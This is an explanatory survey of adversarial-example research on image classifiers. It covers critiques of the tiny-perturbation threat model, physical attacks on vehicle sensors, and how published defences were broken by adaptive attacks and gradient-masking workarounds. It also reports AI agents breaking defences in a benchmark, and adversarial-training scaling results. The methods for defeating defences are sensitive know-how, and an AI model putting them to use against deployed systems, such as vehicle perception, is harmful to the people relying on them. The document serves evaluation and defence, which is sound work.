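In the simplest attack Gilmer and colleagues considered, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model makes a mistake. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on unmodified inputs.

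Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with the others about how much this matters. An attacker can find some errors reliably and exploit them again and again, even if such inputs almost never occur by chance. Goodfellow thought that designers should estimate how often attackers will appear and weigh the two kinds of error accordingly. Ilyas and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, for example, had 95.3% clean accuracy and 0% under an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.5, against 90.8% and 70.9% for their adversarially trained one. If p is the share of inputs that come from such attackers, and all errors are equally costly, the two networks do equally well when

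95.3(1 − p) = 90.8(1 − p) + 70.9p,

which gives p ≈ 6%. Adversarial training is worth its cost above that share, but only if the attackers keep to the limit.

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had withstood many attempts to break it within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues tested it without that limit. One attack changed only background pixels, by any amount, and left the digit easy to read. Accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no information about the network, drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

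### Networks that are not sensitive enough

If the limit were raised enough to cover such attacks, an attacker could turn one digit into another, which would change the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied changes that alter an input's true class but leave the network's answer the same, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

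In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, but networks trained to ignore changes of that size still labelled it 3. To produce such images automatically, the researchers took a digit, found a similar-looking digit of another class, and changed the first to look more like the second, within a fixed limit. One of them also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the images. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

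Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified defence, which came with a proof that the network would keep the correct label for at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the automatic examples, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the true label never changes within that limit.

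A perfect score would be no better, because a network with 100% robust accuracy at this limit would have to give every altered test digit its original label, even when people now read the digit as a different number.

The ordinary test does not reveal this because MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white. Two different digits usually differ by almost 1 in at least one pixel, so changing the pixels of both by up to 0.4 cannot make them identical, and a network can still tell them apart. The test set contains few of the grey, in-between digits on which the network and people disagree. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could do better than guessing.

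Adversarial training made networks less sensitive to changes that alter a digit's class. When people judged that a perturbation within a limit of 0.3 had changed the class, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and Mądry and colleagues' network never did. Networks trained against larger perturbations did worse, and even those trained at limits below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to patterns that are too robust. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and is hardly affected by small changes, but it does not make a digit an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem without removing it.

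A different measure of size would not easily solve this either. On one ImageNet photograph, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A network should change its label for the first perturbation but not the second, so no single ℓ2 limit is right for both. An ideal measure would always put two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes. Anyone with such a measure could classify any picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues use this to prove that finding the measure is as hard as solving the original task.

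The experiments used MNIST because it was the only image set for which researchers had networks that withstood large perturbations. The problem should be much smaller at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, although people sometimes disagree with the official labels of attacked images. Earlier work cited by Tramèr and colleagues found that perturbations of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. Some defences already aimed at 32/255, which is above that level, so a high score there might be a bad sign.

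### Visible changes to real objects

Research on physical attacks has mostly dropped the requirement that changes be tiny. In 2017 Evtimov and colleagues altered stop signs in ways that Gilmer and colleagues called "far from subtle". ShapeShifter, a method from 2018, produced stop signs that a widely used object detector consistently misclassified as other objects.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys later experiments in which printed patterns hid pedestrians from both ordinary and infrared detectors, marks resembling dirt on the road made a lane-keeping system steer left, and posters on the road made detectors report objects that were not there. Gupta and Passerone rate the skill needed to use a printed patch against a camera as low. They also warn that the usual defences tend to reduce accuracy on unaltered images and slow the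 system down, which matters in a vehicle that has to react immediately.

Some of these attacks are invisible to people, but the changes they make to the camera's image are not small. GhostStripe, for example, uses flickering light that people cannot see but that leaves stripes across the recorded image. An attacker who wants to avoid notice in the street therefore doesn't need to keep within a pixel limit.

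Other attacks affect how a vehicle judges distance. A stereo system compares the views from two cameras, and the further an object shifts between them, the closer it is. Repeated patterns can cause errors because they match at several shifts. If stripes repeat every 20 pixels and the true shift is 30 pixels, a shift of 50 fits equally well and would make the object seem 40% closer.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) described this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the system behind it underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger braking. A small pattern in the right place could have this effect. However, repetition does not always work. In a test in *DepthVanish*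 (2025), the estimated distance to a simple repeated patch 7 metres away was 7.1 metres.

Errors that hide an obstacle can be more dangerous. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) reports that patterned surfaces designed to blend an object into its background made a complete driving system miss obstacles and plan unsafe paths.

These experiments show that visible changes can cause serious errors, but not that criminals use them. Gilmer and colleagues' objection about effort still applies, since knocking over a sign is easier than designing a pattern for it. The Florida result matters even without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects can produce the same error. The researchers also developed defences that address the ambiguity. The defence for conventional algorithms detects repeated patterns and avoids choosing a wrong match.

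### When a small test is informative

Supporters of the standard test reply that Goodfellow and colleagues intended it as a toy problem that was easy to score, not as a description of a real attack, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Researchers can compare defences on it precisely, whereas nobody has a formula for "unsuspicious". If a network fails when the attacker may change each pixel by only 8/255, it should not do better against an attacker with more freedom.

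That inference is valid when the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. Someone who can alter an uploaded image in any way that preserves its content can also make tiny changes, so a network that fails the tiny-perturbation test will also fail against that person, if they have the knowledge or the number of attempts that the test assumes. The inference does not hold for someone who can only put stickers on a sign. Stickers change a few pixels a lot, while the ℓ∞ test changes every pixel slightly, so a network could fail the test and still withstand stickers.

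Passing a test with tiny perturbations doesn't guarantee robustness to larger or different changes, but the training that improves the score might still help against them. Kang, Sun and colleagues measured how much it helps in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They adversarially trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked them with six kinds of change not used in ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training, including warping, artificial fog and artificial snow. A score of 100 means that a network does as well against an attack as the best networks trained against that attack. The table shows some of their results.

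| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Average score on six unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best limit | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Moderate ℓ∞ training tripled the score on unseen changes, and ℓ2 training did better, improving results against every kind of unseen change except fog. The hope that progress on the toy problem would carry over was therefore partly right. But as the strength of ℓ∞ training increased from 4/255 to 32/255, the ℓ∞ score rose by 16 points while the score on unseen changes fell by more than 10. Anyone choosing a network by its ℓ∞ score alone would have picked one that did worse on unseen changes. Training against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks hardly helped, raising the best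 average from 50.7 to 50.9.

AugMix, which trains a network on randomly altered images, raised a standard network's average score against unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing clean accuracy. Adversarial training gave a much larger gain, but the AugMix result shows that a network can improve against these attacks without training on adversarial examples.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which tests 23 kinds of perturbation on six data sets, cites earlier evidence that, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to common artificial changes, such as simulated fog, is only weakly related to robustness to natural ones. Gilmer and colleagues had recommended testing defences on kinds of change not used in training, but they also wanted each security claim tied to a real system and to the attacks people make on it.

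## Whether published defences survived attack

Most published defences have done badly even on the standard test, in which the attacker may make only tiny changes. Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly taken defences that looked successful, designed an attack for each one, and found little or no protection. Carlini, Rando and colleagues report in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) that such attacks have defeated over thirty peer-reviewed defences.

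### Defensive distillation

Most classifiers end with a softmax, which converts a raw score for each label into a probability. Papernot and colleagues (2015) changed this step in an early defence, described in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network whose softmax first divided the scores by a "temperature" of up to 100, which makes the probabilities less extreme. They then trained a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and set its temperature back to 1 for normal use. On MNIST, attacks succeeded 91% of the time when the training temperature was 1 and 0.5% of the time when it was 100.

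Defensive distillation worked by making the gradient vanish. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger than usual, and these stay large when the temperature is set back to 1 after training. Suppose an ordinary network with two labels scores the correct one 5 points higher than the wrong one. The wrong label then has a probability of about 0.7%. After distillation the gap is 500 points, and the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The 32-bit numbers that networks normally use cannot represent anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. The gradient then also becomes zero, so an attack that follows it never leaves its starting point.

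Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the scores again before the softmax and made two other small changes to a standard attack. It then produced the label they had chosen for 96.4% of MNIST images. In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they avoided the softmax altogether by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · max(highest other score − target label's score, −κ),

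where κ sets how confident the wrong answer must be. This attack and two variants succeeded on every image they tried, from both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distilled networks did need somewhat larger perturbations, with an average ℓ2 length of 2.2 instead of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.60 instead of 0.33 on CIFAR-10. But raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had no measurable effect on the length needed on MNIST.

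Carlini and Wagner also defeated the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They altered images of digits so that an undefended network misclassified them with very high confidence (κ = 40), and nearly all of these images also fooled the distilled network. The distilled network still had adversarial examples, which the earlier attacks had failed to find.

### Ten methods of detection

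Because adversarial examples were so hard to classify correctly, other researchers tried to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers on detection. An attacker who knew the method could evade all ten. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as MNIST digits. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed even when the attacker did not know about them.

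One method trained the network to use an eleventh label, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker did not know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner's attack, designed with knowledge of the extra label, treated it as one more answer to avoid. It succeeded every time, with perturbations only 10% larger on average.

Another detector, which examined the network's internal values, caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10 but only 81% of stronger ones, while raising false alarms on 28% of normal images. An attack designed to evade the detector defeated it completely.

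A third method relied on a statistical difference between normal and altered digits that turned out to be an artifact of the MNIST dataset. The outermost pixels of MNIST images are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks changed them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such blank border.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) found in *Adversarial Example Defenses* that combining weak defences gave little more protection than each gave alone, because an attacker could evade all of them at once.

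### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, which hides useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Nine defences accepted for ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found gradient masking in seven of them. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

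Rounding is a simple example. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image, in the hope of erasing small perturbations. A pixel value of 0.64 becomes 0.6. Nudging it to 0.641 still gives 0.6, so the slope of the rounding step is zero. Suppose also that the network's loss would rise at a rate of 3 if the rounded value increased. The chain rule multiplies the two rates:

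3 × 0 = 0.

PGD therefore gets no information about which way to move the pixel. But raising the pixel by only 0.02, to 0.66, changes the rounded value from 0.6 to 0.7 and raises the loss by about 0.3.

Athalye and colleagues replaced the rounding with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. Because rounding changes a value only slightly, the stand-in can simply return its input, which gives it a slope of 1. The gradient becomes

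3 × 1 = 3,

and the attack raises the pixel. The attacker still uses the real rounding step to compute the network's answer, so any adversarial example found this way works on the real defence. The stand-in gradient is only approximately right, and the attack may need more steps to compensate. It can still do a lot of damage: if pixel values are evenly spread, about 62% of them are within 8/255 of a point where the rounded value jumps.

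Other defences mask gradients by choosing a random transformation for each image, which makes a gradient from one random choice misleading for the next. Attackers can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random choices. The designers of one such defence, which randomly resized and padded images, had called an attack over many choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out and reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. Others process an image through so many steps that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows uncontrollably, and attackers can often bypass those steps with a stand-in too.

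The table gives the robust accuracy that designers claimed and that Athalye and colleagues found.

| Defence | Images | Claimed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
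| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

A method that randomly switches off units in the network also fell to 0% accuracy, and a detection method fell to 5%. Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator, was the only defence that failed partially, keeping 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with their own tests.

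Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers' white-box attack left the adversarially trained version with 80% accuracy, but examples made for a different network reduced it to 67%. This gap was a sign that the white-box attack was weak, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and should do at least as well. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Because the encoding had weakened the attack used in training, the network never learned to resist a strong one.

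They listed this and four other signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack fails on some images even with no limit on the perturbation.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient descent finds none.
- Raising the limit does not make the attack more successful.

Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not reveal every case, but many researchers still took their absence as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

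Reviewers can miss even obvious signs of a faulty evaluation. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini demonstrated this with a CIFAR-10 defence that had recently appeared at a top security conference. The network's clean accuracy was 92%, and running its designers' own attack on a sample of images raised the accuracy to 100%. Carlini changed one character in the code so that the attack moved in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

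### Thirteen defences and adaptive attacks

Hardly any papers on defences in 2017 included an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether defences had improved as a result. They chose thirteen from leading conferences to represent a variety of ideas, and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below what their designers had claimed. Most became only about as accurate under attack as an undefended network. The designers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

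Tramèr and colleagues selected the thirteen defences before attacking them and reported every result, so the defences were not chosen for being easy to break. The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried.

Designers often tested a new defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it. In other cases, the attack searched for the perturbation with the highest loss, but a high loss did not reliably go with a wrong label, so even a perfect search could fail. Some defences had so many parts that their designers attacked all of them at once, when disabling one or two would have been enough.

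One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can change which values are largest, so the network's output changes abruptly and its gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. In such cases, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying other search methods, including black-box attacks that need no gradients.

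Detectors required a different attack, in which the attacker picks a normal image from another class and alters the original until the network's internal values match those of the chosen image. A detector that examines those values then finds nothing unusual.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

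### AutoAttack and what a failed attack shows

AutoAttack, published the same year, automates as much of the testing as possible. It combines four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD that maximise different losses. APGD-CE uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss. APGD-DLR divides the gap between the correct label's score and the best wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that raise the loss.

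The loss in APGD-DLR is a ratio of two gaps between the network's scores, so multiplying every score by 100 leaves it unchanged. This counters defensive distillation, which works by inflating the scores. Square Attack needs only the network's scores, so it can succeed when gradients are useless.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining attacks matters because they often succeed on different images. If a network labels every clean image correctly and two attacks each fool 30% of them, with no overlap, testing with either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but the true figure is at most 40%.

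A fixed set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, can still miss adversarial examples. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, describes a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The later attack targets a kind of gradient masking in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and pulls the search in a poor direction. Talluri also cites evidence that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.

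Mistakes in the attack software can also make a defence look robust. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks and scored each by how close it came to the best results of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, nominally the same attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The difference came from details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

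Failed attacks cannot prove a defence secure, however many there are, because one successful perturbation is enough to defeat it. At the 8/255 limit, each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values can take up to 17 brightness levels, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ different perturbations. A 1,000-step attack tests 1,000 of them. Good gradients make the search far more efficient than guessing, but it may still miss the worst case. Only a certified defence, which comes with a proof, can rule out every perturbation within the limit.

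A failed attack can make a weak defence look partly successful, as Carlini and Wagner found when they tested ten detection methods. One method ran a network 30 times on each image, switching off random units each time, and rejected images on which the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from their first adaptive attack. They then worked out that their loss function varied too much in size for gradient descent to use, replaced it, and defeated the detector.

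### Purification and other recent defences

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both attempted purification, which uses an image generator to remove the perturbation before classification. Later defences used diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures from noise by removing the noise in many small steps. The defence adds random noise to the image, which should drown out the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes both. The many steps and random noise also make gradients hard to compute correctly.

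Talluri reports that in 2025 Kassis and colleagues showed that the robustness of purification defences collapses when the attacker computes the gradients correctly and the tester properly accounts for randomness. Earlier tests had used faulty gradients and purified each image only once. The defence still failed when it took a majority vote over several purified copies. Another team independently reached the same conclusion.

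Testing each image only once can greatly overstate security. If each altered image is misclassified in 30% of random trials, testing each one once will give a robust accuracy of about 70%. But an attacker who can submit the same image ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Talluri recommends at least 50 trials per image.

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's 2024 defence, "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", combines predictions made at several image scales. A reply attributed its apparent robustness to gradient masking. Newer defences include PadNet (2026), whose designers claim that it withstands adaptive attacks. That claim alone is weak evidence, since designers had also tried adaptive attacks on most of the thirteen defences broken in 2020.

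### AI agents as attackers

Breaking a defence used to take an expert's time, which limited how many defences anyone checked. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how often an AI agent can break defences unaided. The agent gets the defence's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

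Carlini and colleagues started with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted on a large research archive over ten years, and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours' work. They ended up with 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers, and added 24 cleaned-up versions from a self-study course. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the final version of the benchmark paper than in the first, and the table combines results from both.

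| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The agent worked in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack, and extend it to many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences. It failed most often at the first stage, usually because the defence altered images with complicated code that the agent could not convert. Other defences contained steps with no obvious gradient, and in one case the agent invented a gradient unrelated to the defence. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right fix. None of the models in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow,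 a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that the outdated library did not contain.

An agent's failure to break a defence is therefore poor evidence that the defence works. An agent may also be unable to score 100%, because some defences give real protection. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, kept slightly more than half of its clean accuracy under a twenty-step attack, so it would count as unbroken.

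These scores date from 2025 and probably understate what AI agents can do now, because agents have become much more capable since then. *Claudini* (2026) describes an AI system that writes new algorithms for attacking language models. Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated was reasonable in 2020 but is already partly out of date. In the first version of the benchmark, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so designers could afford to have agents attack every new defence before publication.

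### An insoluble problem or poor testing?

This record may mean that the problem is close to insoluble. Researchers have written thousands of papers on it, and defences based on very different ideas have failed. Defences kept failing even after testing improved and detailed guidelines appeared. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes progress as slow even on this "toy" problem.

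The other reading is that most of these defences never addressed the problem and that poor testing hid this. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, noted that the thirteen defences failed in basically the same way as those of 2018, by making gradient descent difficult. Several of the papers included long arguments that their defences did not do this. Failures with a shared cause are much weaker evidence that a problem is insoluble than failures of many independent ideas would be.

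Carlini also gave reasons why flawed defences keep appearing. Good tests are hard to design, and researchers who break their own defence after months of work have nothing to publish. Each major conference was receiving between 50 and 100 papers on defences, more than the few qualified reviewers could check. If 75 flawed papers are submitted and each has a 5% chance of being accepted, about four will be published. Reviewers also tended to reject papers with modest claims, which favoured the defences most likely to be wrong. The failure rate of published defences is therefore a poor guide to how many of the underlying ideas have some value. Tramèr and colleagues explicitly did not rule out that some of the techniques they defeated might help in another form.

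The broken defences support the second reading more strongly, though they also show that publishing better guidelines was not enough. The best evidence that the problem itself is hard comes from the defences that survived attack. Carlini pointed out in his talk that the best CIFAR-10 scores under AutoAttack had levelled off in the four years after 2020, and gradient masking cannot explain why sound defences stopped improving. But the problem is not completely insoluble, since Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network below what its designers had claimed.

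## How far adversarial training has come

Mądry and colleagues made their network resist attack by training it on adversarial examples generated against it as it learned. Nearly all the networks with the best robustness scores on CIFAR-10 today use this method, called adversarial training. The highest accuracy under AutoAttack has risen from 44% for their network to about 74%.

### Attack, then update

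Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where L is the loss, f is the network with weights θ, and E is the average over the training data. Suppose an image had only three possible perturbations, with losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5. Training changes the weights to reduce the 1.5. If that loss falls to 0.8 and the others stay the same, the perturbation with a loss of 0.9 becomes the worst, and the next update works on that one.

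Trainers use PGD to approximate the inner maximum. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used these steps on CIFAR-10:

1. Take a batch of one or two thousand training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the limit of 8/255.
3. Keep the weights fixed and take ten PGD steps of 2/255, which raise the loss.
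4. Keep the altered images fixed and compute how the loss depends on each weight. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. Discard the perturbations and start again with the next batch.

Old perturbations are of little use because they target weights that have since changed. The attack in step 3 also has to be strong, as the failure of thermometer encoding showed.

Adversarial training is as old as the study of adversarial examples in deep networks. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial digits into the training set of a small network, but their search for each perturbation was slow. The one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 was fast enough to generate new examples throughout training. Mądry and colleagues then stated the goal as a min-max problem and trained against a multi-step attack.

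Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training, mainly because of the attack. An ordinary update runs the network forwards once and then computes the gradient for the weights, which takes about as much computation as two more forward runs, for a total of three. Each PGD step needs a forward run and a gradient for the pixels, which together equal about two forward runs, so ten steps take about 20. Bartoldson and colleagues' training loss also compares the network's answers for clean and attacked images, which brings their total to 27, nine times that of an ordinary update. By the same count, a seven-step attack with a plain loss would take nearly six times as much computation as ordinary training.

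### The record on CIFAR-10

The table gives RobustBench scores as of April 2026 for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. All the networks are WideResNets, a common convolutional design, and the numbers after each name give the depth in layers and the relative width. TRADES, from 2019, is the variant that compares answers for clean and attacked images, and it used a very slightly smaller limit. Synthetic images are pictures in the style of CIFAR-10 made by an image generator.

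| Training | Network | Images added | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28-10 | None | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 70-16 | Extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
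| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under attack for their adversarially trained model. Years of better attacks have lowered that figure by less than two points, while some other defences fell to 0%.

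The record score rose by nearly 22 points between Mądry and colleagues' network and late 2020, and by about 8 more by 2024. Progress slowed after 2020 but did not stop, so Carlini's remark that scores levelled off is a little too strong.

Most of the later gains came from more training images. When Gowal and colleagues added photographs in 2020, the score of a 70-16 network rose by 8.7 points. A year later they did slightly better with synthetic images. Zekai Wang's group used a better generator and gained another 4.6 points with half as many images. These projects also differed in other ways, such as how long they trained, so the data may not explain all of the gains.

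Wu, Song and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They trained the same vision transformer repeatedly, changing only the share of synthetic images. Without synthetic images, the network trained on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures about a thousand times, and its accuracy under forty-step PGD was 56.9%. That accuracy rose to 73.6% with synthetic images alone and 73.8% with nine synthetic images for every real one. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77% to 94%.

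Networks trained without added images have improved very little since 2020. Of the ranked networks trained on only the original 50,000 images, the best scores 58.09%, less than a percentage point above Gowal and colleagues' 57.14%.

Larger networks helped less than more data did. With 100 million synthetic images, Gowal and colleagues scored 63.38% with a network of 36 million parameters (adjustable weights) and 66.10% with one of 267 million. Making the network seven times larger added 2.7 points.

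Some apparent records disappeared under stronger attacks. MeanSparse, which adds a processing step to a trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack when applied to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. An attack using Athalye and colleagues' stand-in technique reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under an adapted attack. Bartoldson and colleagues' network therefore still ranked first in April 2026.

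### Other image sets and later results

The ranking omits some strong results. Wu and colleagues' largest transformer scored 74.97% on CIFAR-10, about 1.3 points above the listed record, with somewhat fewer parameters than Bartoldson and colleagues' network. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, the transformer scored 44.07%, compared with 42.66% for the best RobustBench entry, Zekai Wang's network.

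On ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255, the highest score in the ranking is 62.12% (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). That figure may be too high, because it comes from testing another MeanSparse network with plain AutoAttack, which overstated the method's scores on both CIFAR datasets.

A much better ImageNet result is also missing from the ranking. It comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), a different group from Zekai Wang's. Their system, AdvXL, reached 71.0%, when the previous best was 59.6%. Their network had a billion parameters and learned from more than a billion captioned images from the web. To save computing, they first trained on shrunken images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-sized images with stronger ones. Training took about 12 times as much computing as it had for the previous best network, and would have taken about 250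 times as much with full-sized images and strong attacks throughout. Accuracy was still rising at the largest scale they tried.

### A scaling law and its limits

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this approach could go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They measured quality by FID, a standard measure of how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, with 0 for a perfect match. The best generator had an FID of 1.65. They then fitted a formula to the results:

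loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data set grows. E is the part that neither can remove. For perfect synthetic images, A is 6.69, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. At the quality of the best generator, B is about 7.5 and E rises to 0.56.

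The record network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. The formula gives

0.06 + 0.08 + 0.56 = 0.70.

In these experiments, robust accuracy was approximately 1.258 − 0.75 × loss. This formula gives 73% here, close to the actual 73.71%. Four-fifths of the predicted loss would remain even with a larger network and more images of the same quality.

Further gains would require much more computing. The computing needed for training is proportional to the size of the network times the size of the data set, so ten times as much would allow both to be about three times as large. By the formula, that would add between two and three percentage points. An unlimited network and data set would reach about 84% with the best generator's images and 90% with perfect ones.

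Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people score about 90% on the same attacked images. Training a network to match that score would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is some 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Training the record network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

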